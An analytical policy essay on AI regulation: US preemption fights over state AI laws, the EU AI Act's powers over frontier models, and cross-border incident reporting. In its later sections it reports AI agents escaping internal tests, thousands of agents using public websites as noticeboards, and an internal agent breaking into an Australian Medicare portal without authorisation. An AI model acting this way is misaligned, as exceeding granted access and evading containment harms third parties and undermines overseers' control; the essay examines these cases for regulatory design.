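President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* that the Commerce Department had to list such laws.

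None of this cancels a state law. A state that lost broadband money could argue that Congress created the programme and never made the money depend on a state's AI laws. But the administration can discourage states from passing laws. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator. The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

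### The fight over Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act set a duty of care against discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the act before it took effect. *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026) describes constitutional claims based on free speech, the dormant Commerce Clause, vagueness and equal protection.

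xAI has no offices in Colorado. It objected that the act would apply to any system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the system was built or used, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). That argument is persuasive against applying the act to a company that never deals with Colorado. It is much weaker where a Colorado employer uses xAI's model to choose whom to hire.

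The Justice Department (2026) joined the case two weeks later. It claimed that the act violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups while exempting efforts to increase diversity. The department did not base this claim on preemption, which would have been difficult to argue without a federal AI statute. The equal protection claim has little bearing on frontier safety laws, which do not classify people by race or sex.

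On 27 April the court paused enforcement at both sides' request. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May that takes effect in January 2027 (Taft, *Colorado Act Legislation*). The new law relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says the law drops many of the disputed provisions, which may leave the court with little or nothing to decide. The lawsuit was apparently still open in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

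Colorado's leaders already disliked the act before the lawsuits. In its complaint, xAI (2026) quotes the state's attorney general calling the law "really problematic" in August 2025. The suits probably sped up a retreat that had already begun, and they produced no ruling on how far a state may regulate an out-of-state developer.

### The FTC's theory

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026 its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement that the executive order had requested. The statement argues that a developer may deceive customers if it secretly distorts a model's answers for ideological reasons, and that federal law displaces any state law requiring such a distortion. The FTC (2026) used Colorado's AI Act as its example, but Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state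 AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed it.

The FTC's proposed policy statement relies on conflict preemption because the FTC Act does not expressly displace state law (Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026)). The International Center for Law & Economics told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with both that law and the FTC Act.

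The FTC's own proposal supports that objection. Under the proposal, companies can avoid deceiving customers by telling them clearly and repeatedly what to expect, according to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*. A developer that had to adjust its model for Colorado could tell its users about the change and obey both laws. The theory would work against a state law that also banned the disclosure, but such a law would be very unusual.

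An FTC policy statement only explains how the agency reads the statute, and after *Loper Bright* a judge would interpret the statute without deferring to that reading. The theory hardly applies to frontier safety laws, since they require plans and reports and do not dictate a model's output.

### A ceiling, a floor or a freeze

Congress can displace far more state law than the President can, and its members have proposed three ways to do so. A ceiling stops states from adding to the federal rules. A floor lets states offer more protection than the federal rules but not less. A freeze suspends state laws for a fixed period.

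The Senate rejected a ten-year freeze on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill with a three-year freeze. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about their use after release (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Trahan's office said the freeze would cover California's training-data law, AB 2013, and that the federal government would take over the three states' frontier safety rules. A group of 203 state legislators opposed the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge other state laws in court.

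Under Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. Congress, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still apply general laws, such as negligence and consumer protection, protect children, and regulate businesses that use AI.

The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal act passes, in which case the laws in California, New York and Illinois would survive. Or it could mean any obligation beyond the federal ones, in which case those states could no longer enforce their stricter provisions. The words "or enforce" slightly favour the broader reading, but a state could argue that they only stop it from enforcing laws it passes later. Congress should write a cutoff date into the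 section.

The ceiling also has a large gap. Section 9(b) would probably block a state requirement to publish an extra test result, but not a much stricter law requiring developers to take reasonable care, as California's SB 1047 would have done, because such a law is not a disclosure, audit or reporting rule. The section would block a state licence, since it covers any approval related to catastrophic risk that a state requires before a model's release. Developers would argue that a reasonable-care law obstructs the federal scheme, and courts might need years to decide.

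Trahan's November outline would replace this ceiling with a floor.

### A 24-hour deadline

Suppose federal law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, as the FRONTIER Act would for a loss of control. A state then passes a law requiring the same report within 24 hours. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, a developer discovers that an agent has escaped from an internal test.

Under section 9(b), the state's deadline would be void, and the developer would have until Thursday morning to report to the federal government. The state might still see the report, because the bill lets state attorneys general opt in to receive certain documents. If federal law set only a floor, the developer would have to tell the state by Tuesday morning and the federal government by Thursday.

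Under the June draft's freeze, the state's power to enforce its rule would depend on whether the incident happened before or after release. This one happened during testing, so a court would probably treat the rule as regulating development and suspend it. If the agent had escaped from a product already on sale, the state could argue that its rule concerned activity after release. The freeze would end after three years unless Congress renewed it, and so would the draft's federal transparency and audit requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The states would then be left to fill the gap.

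| | New state deadline of 24 hours | California's existing deadline of 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (section 9(b)) | Void | Depends on what "new" means, but the federal 72 hours applies anyway |
| Floor (November outline) | Stands | Gives way to 72 hours |
| Three-year freeze (June draft) | Suspended for incidents in development, probably stands after release | Probably the same |

### Who decides what is "more protective"?

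If federal law sets a floor, someone has to decide whether a state's law is more protective. If the statute doesn't name anyone, judges will decide when a developer sues or refuses to comply. A 24-hour reporting deadline is more protective than a 72-hour one if everything else is equal, but the laws may also differ in what they cover. Suppose the state's 24-hour rule applies only when someone is hurt, while the federal 72-hour rule also covers stolen model weights. A judge who compared the laws as a whole might find the federal one more protective and throw out the state's deadline. Congress should require judges to compare the laws rule by rule, which would preserve both protections by keeping the state's deadline for injuries and the federal rule for everything else.

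Some comparisons between state and federal rules need technical knowledge. A state might require developers to publish every jailbreak within a week, which would warn users but also teach attackers. The Clean Air Act has a procedure for disputes like this. California may set its own car emission standards if it determines that its standards as a whole protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency must then grant a waiver unless it finds a specific fault. However, the first Trump administration withdrew part of a waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. An AI statute could avoid some of this instability by letting the federal regulator give an opinion but having a court decide. The state's rule should stay in force until the court decides.

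### The price of fifty rulebooks

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that federal preemption would save the US government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster adoption of AI (Broadband Breakfast). The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

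Even if the figure were right, it would be weak evidence about frontier safety laws. The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and a ceiling like section 9(b) would not affect most kinds of state AI law. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that many of the laws passed in 2024 dealt with matters such as fake sexual images and political advertisements.

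Different state rules add compliance costs, particularly for a small company that sells in every state. But the three frontier laws mainly cover companies that can afford lawyers, and they share most of their text, so a developer that has written one plan and one reporting procedure has done most of the work of complying with all three.

### What Congress did with older technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, found that when Congress displaced state laws in earlier industries, it usually did so to keep a national market uniform, to restrain a single state with unusual rules, or to use federal expertise. It rarely displaced them without putting a federal rule in their place.

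Car emissions and food labelling rules show how such bargains come about. California limited car emissions in the early 1960s, and manufacturers asked for national standards only after New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own. In 1967 Congress overrode state emissions rules but exempted California, and the industry adapted to two standards. When several states considered food-labelling laws in the late 1980s, Congress wrote strict national rules that states could enforce but not change.

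Congress can also quickly override a single state's law. Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, and less than a month after its law took effect, President Obama signed a federal act replacing it with a much weaker standard. This weakens the argument for displacing state AI laws before a state goes too far. Colorado, the only outlier that Fu and Phillips-Robins identified in 2025, has since retreated without action by Congress.

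They think the case for federal control is strongest for model development, which is a national business, and for risks such as biological weapons, where the federal government has more expertise. They also warn that a single national regulator can become a bottleneck, a common complaint about the regulation of nuclear power and medicines. A freeze on state laws with no federal rules behind it also has a legal problem, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not simply order states not to legislate. Congress has to regulate the companies themselves, or at least give them a federal right to operate free of state rules.

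This history suggests that Congress should displace the states' rules on a subject only when a federal regulator has real power over it. The FRONTIER Act only partly meets that condition. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model or require particular safeguards, but only against an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the regulator may be able to demand fuller safety plans but not safer models, so a floor is the better choice for now. Congress could still make the format of incident reports uniform, since developers gain from filing one form and states lose very little. If Congress later gives the regulator power to set safety standards, a ceiling on those standards would be easier to justify.

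A federal floor may be hard to enact even though Democrats will control the next Congress. President Trump called for a national standard that forbids conflicting state laws in his order, so he may veto a bill that protects them. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau and colleagues), well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. If nothing passes, the state laws remain in force, so their supporters have less reason to compromise than the companies do.

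## How can one model answer to regulators in several countries?

A developer may owe duties under EU, Australian and Californian law for the same model. The US Supreme Court can resolve disputes between states and Congress, but no court has authority over every country where a frontier model is sold. The European Union has gone furthest in addressing this, because one law, the AI Act, applies in 27 countries and one regulator enforces it against frontier developers.

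### A safety law built on trade

The EU, like Congress, has only the powers that its founding documents list. Its member states kept most of their power over public health, and the treaties largely stop the EU from harmonising national health laws as an end in itself. But the EU can replace national rules that obstruct trade, and when it does, it must aim for a high level of health and safety protection. The AI Act rests mainly on this power. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) opens by repeating the Act's stated purpose, which is to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

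In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising, partly because banning advertisements on posters and ashtrays did not help trade between member states. The AI Act is much easier to justify on trade grounds, since 27 sets of national rules would make it hard to sell one model across Europe. But a rule for a model that nobody offers in the EU would be harder to justify.

### The duty and the code

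Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", whether the risks come from developing, selling or using the model. The Act defines systemic risks broadly, to include foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. Developers must also test their models, keep them secure and report serious incidents, but the Act does not list the safeguards they need. This amounts to a general duty of care, and the regulator's demands under it must be proportionate.

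The Code of Practice gives the duty content. A developer that signs its safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and must not release a model that exceeds that level. Before release it must send the regulator a report on the model's risks and safeguards, as BCLP, a law firm, explains. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

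Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that follows neither the code nor an official European standard must show the European Commission, the EU's executive, that it complies by "alternative adequate means" (EU AI Act). Britain's codes of practice on workplace safety work similarly.

Developers still choose their own level of acceptable risk, but an official can reject their choice, unlike under the American state laws. A developer that promises in its plan only to have a committee consider the risk of biological weapons could comply in California, but the Commission could find that it had failed to mitigate the risk.

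### One regulator for 27 countries

National authorities enforce most of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over general-purpose models and acts through its AI Office, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. This makes sense because the model is the same in every member state. If 27 national authorities oversaw it instead, each would need its own team of expert testers, and they might reach different conclusions about the same test.

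Europe's experience with privacy law also supports a central regulator. That law gives the leading role to the country where a company has its main European office. Ireland therefore became responsible for many of the largest technology companies, and critics blamed it for long delays. The disadvantage of centralising is that if the Commission is slow, or is lenient with American companies during trade talks, no national authority can act in its place.

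Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to:

- demand documents and information from a developer
- evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary, or appoint independent experts to do so
- require safeguards if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk
- restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

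According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), a developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe the EU €600 million in fines, whereas California can demand at most $1 million for one violation.

In the European Commission's published text of the AI Act, Article 93 lets the Commission ask developers to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and legal representatives, but does not mention Article 55, which contains the main safety duty. To make a developer fix a breach of that duty, the Commission would apparently have to evaluate the model first, restrict its sale or threaten a fine. An evaluation can reveal that a model is dangerous, but it may not reveal that nobody was monitoring the developer's tests. Adding Article 55 to the list in Article 93 would solve this.

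### The first formal steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

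In September a Commission spokesman said developers should "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have used these powers to restrict a model or fine a frontier developer.

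Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, cites a Euronews report, unverified by her outlet, that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about their agents' break-ins. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly mentions risks from development, that some of the models involved were already on sale, and that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that has reached the internet is arguably in real-world conditions even if its developer meant to keep it in a laboratory. The Commission's argument is good for models already on sale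 and uncertain for those never released outside the company. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the rules can cover a model used only internally if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU, but a test may meet neither condition.

### What counts as a serious incident?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. Under the EU's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes one of these results:

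- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act requires a report "without undue delay". Under the code, developers have two to 15 days to report, depending on the incident's severity, and must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve it (Future of Life Institute (2025)). A serious cybersecurity breach has a five-day deadline.

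It is hard to tell which incidents count as "serious". OpenAI sent the Commission a report about DseWiki, a German website that 3,103 agents had used as a noticeboard, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). But it sent no formal report about RubyGems, a software platform that its agents reportedly also used to communicate, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, but that future incidents may fall outside the rule.

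### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

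Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The agency that runs Medicare took the portal offline on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

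OpenAI and Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that developers could choose whether to notify the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Their claim seems to have been broadly correct.

| Authority | Rule in August 2026 | Did OpenAI have to report? |
|---|---|---|
| Australian government | None for a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's system | Apparently not |
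| EU AI Office | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Unclear, probably not |
| California | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Probably not |
| US federal government | No general duty to report dangerous AI behaviour | No |

In Europe, OpenAI could argue that nobody was hurt, that the agent was internal, and that any risk was to Australia and not "at Union level". Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". The Commission could reply that breaking into a foreign government's server is a serious cybersecurity breach whatever the agent took. In California, the harm was too small to meet most of the definition of a reportable incident, and the agent got around the portal's controls rather than deceiving OpenAI. So possibly no authority anywhere had a clear right to know that an AI agent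 had broken into a government server.

If all these places had required a report, OpenAI would have faced different deadlines and needed a separate form for each authority. Counting from 12 August, reports would have been due by 15 August under a 72-hour rule like the one Australia applies to companies that suffer intrusions, by 17 August under the European code's five-day limit, and by 27 August under California's 15-day limit.

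OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts, but now thought it better to warn people before its information was complete (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about such incidents.

In November the Australian government announced it would require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and create a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties. It plans to introduce the bill in 2027, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The law should also name one office to receive reports, because an email to a general inbox caused a delay of several days.

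### Following the strictest large market

Countries can rely on the rules of the strictest market that developers are unwilling to lose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the EU's code may shape expectations for frontier AI around the world. This approach needs no treaty, and it works well for precautions that a developer takes once for every customer. If the European Commission makes a developer protect its model weights from theft, Australians benefit too. The approach works badly for filters and labels, because a developer can switch them on for European users alone.

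A developer can also choose not to release a model in a particular market. In 2024 Meta decided not to release a new model in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. EU regulation also gives other countries little control or information. The Commission could recall a model in Europe while it stayed on sale in Australia. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential reports with foreign regulators that agree to keep them confidential, but does not require it to warn those regulators.

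The country with the strictest rules may also restrict the wrong thing. In June 2026, a US order based on nationality cut off access to two models for customers everywhere, including those in countries whose governments had no say in it.

### Recognising each other's audits

Regulators can instead agree to accept each other's inspections. American and European regulators already do this for many medicine factories, so one visit can satisfy both. Frontier AI has few developers and few qualified testers, so sharing the work is attractive.

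Regulators that rely on another country's approval can all repeat the same mistake. Foreign regulators had largely relied on American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the US regulator had delegated much of its checking to Boeing. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China and the EU grounded the aircraft after the second crash, before the United States did. They could do this because they had kept the power to stop flights when they accepted American certification.

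Recognition also requires audits that measure the same thing. An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer followed its own plan, but the Commission would learn little from that about whether the plan was good enough. Regulators should therefore share the underlying test results, repeat a sample of the tests and reach their own conclusions.

### Adopting the same law

Australia's states and territories control most workplace safety law. In 2008 they agreed with the federal government to write a model act. It requires businesses to protect workers and others "so far as is reasonably practicable". A national body maintains the text, but each government passes and enforces its own version. A company can therefore learn one set of duties, while voters can still hold their own legislators responsible.

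The method is slow. The first governments brought the act into force in 2012, Western Australia followed in 2022, and Victoria never adopted it. Governments have amended their versions too, for example by adding an offence of industrial manslaughter at different times. Countries would probably do worse than Australian states, which share a federal government that can press them to agree. A decade is too long to wait for a complete code of safety rules for frontier AI.

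Incident reporting is a better place to start, because governments can agree on a form and a deadline without agreeing on how safe a model must be. The Commission already wants reports under its rules on high-risk AI systems to align with a common framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (European Commission). A shared rule could require the developer to send one report within 72 hours to a named office in every participating country where it operates or the incident occurred. Under that rule, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by 15 August and could have taken the portal offline a month earlier.
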